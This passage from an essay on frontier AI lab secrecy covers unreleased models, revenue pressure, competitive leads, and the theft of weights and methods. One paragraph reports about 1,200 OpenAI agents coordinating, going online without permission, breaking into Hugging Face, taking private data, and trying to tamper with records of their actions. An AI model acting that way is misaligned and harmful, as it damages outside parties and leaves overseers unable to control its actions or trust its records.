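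*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, mainly because they doubted that anyone could control the models well enough to release them safely. Withholding models for this reason would affect rivals in much the same way as withholding them to protect a lead. The secrecy isn't complete, however. Anthropic's research version of Claude became known for its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI has published its own unreleased model's proofs, so competitors can see what is possible.

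Labs' need for money discourages stricter secrecy. Ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues included the argument that labs need revenue and investors too much to hold models back. One start-up founder said that researchers worry about superintelligence while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it now also has public shareholders to satisfy.

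A lab can get some of the revenue without selling its best model. One researcher expected companies to keep the large model and sell smaller ones distilled from it. Buck expects labs to move toward finished products, such as research assistants that hide most of the steps the model takes, because these have higher profit margins than direct access to the model. Customers of such products would also learn less about the model. The lab still has to offer something better than its competitors, so how much it can hold back depends on how far ahead it already is.

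### Rivals and thieves will have AI too

The figures for a three-month lead assume that rivals take as long to catch up as they do now. If AI speeds up rediscovery as much as it speeds up the leader's research, the two effects cancel out. With efficiency growing 30-fold a year, the lead would shrink to about one month and again give the leader an efficiency advantage of about 1.3 times. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 show that two labs' models can reach the same result at almost the same time.

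Stricter secrecy would help most if one lab had an automated AI researcher clearly better than everyone else's and kept it inside the company. That lab would pull ahead and could also stay silent for longer. The leading labs are currently too close together for this, though an unreleased model could have given one of them a larger advantage than outsiders can see.

AI may also make secrets easier to steal. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main repository may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it. AsiaOne reports that the engineer charged with bugging an OpenAI conference room allegedly used an in-house AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. RAND's experts worried that coding assistants with broad access could reveal one team's secrets to another, and the level 4 measures ban assistants that run outside the lab's own machines. A lab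 that relies on AI for its research would have to give its models access to many compartments or accept slower work from them.

The models themselves can break the rules. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. The agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained private information there and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Agents that can do this could also leak a lab's methods, whether or not anyone asked them to.

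As models take over research from people, stealing a model's weights becomes a way to steal future methods too. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal the weights of an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. In Dean's forecast, China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and removes most of a six-month lead. Weights are in some respects easier to guard than ideas. They sit on known servers and fill about two terabytes, while Dean counts the loss of a single kilobyte of a month's best ideas as a serious leak. But even if a lab had cut the number of people who knew its methods to a few dozen, its stolen weights could help a rival with enough chips rediscover many of those methods.
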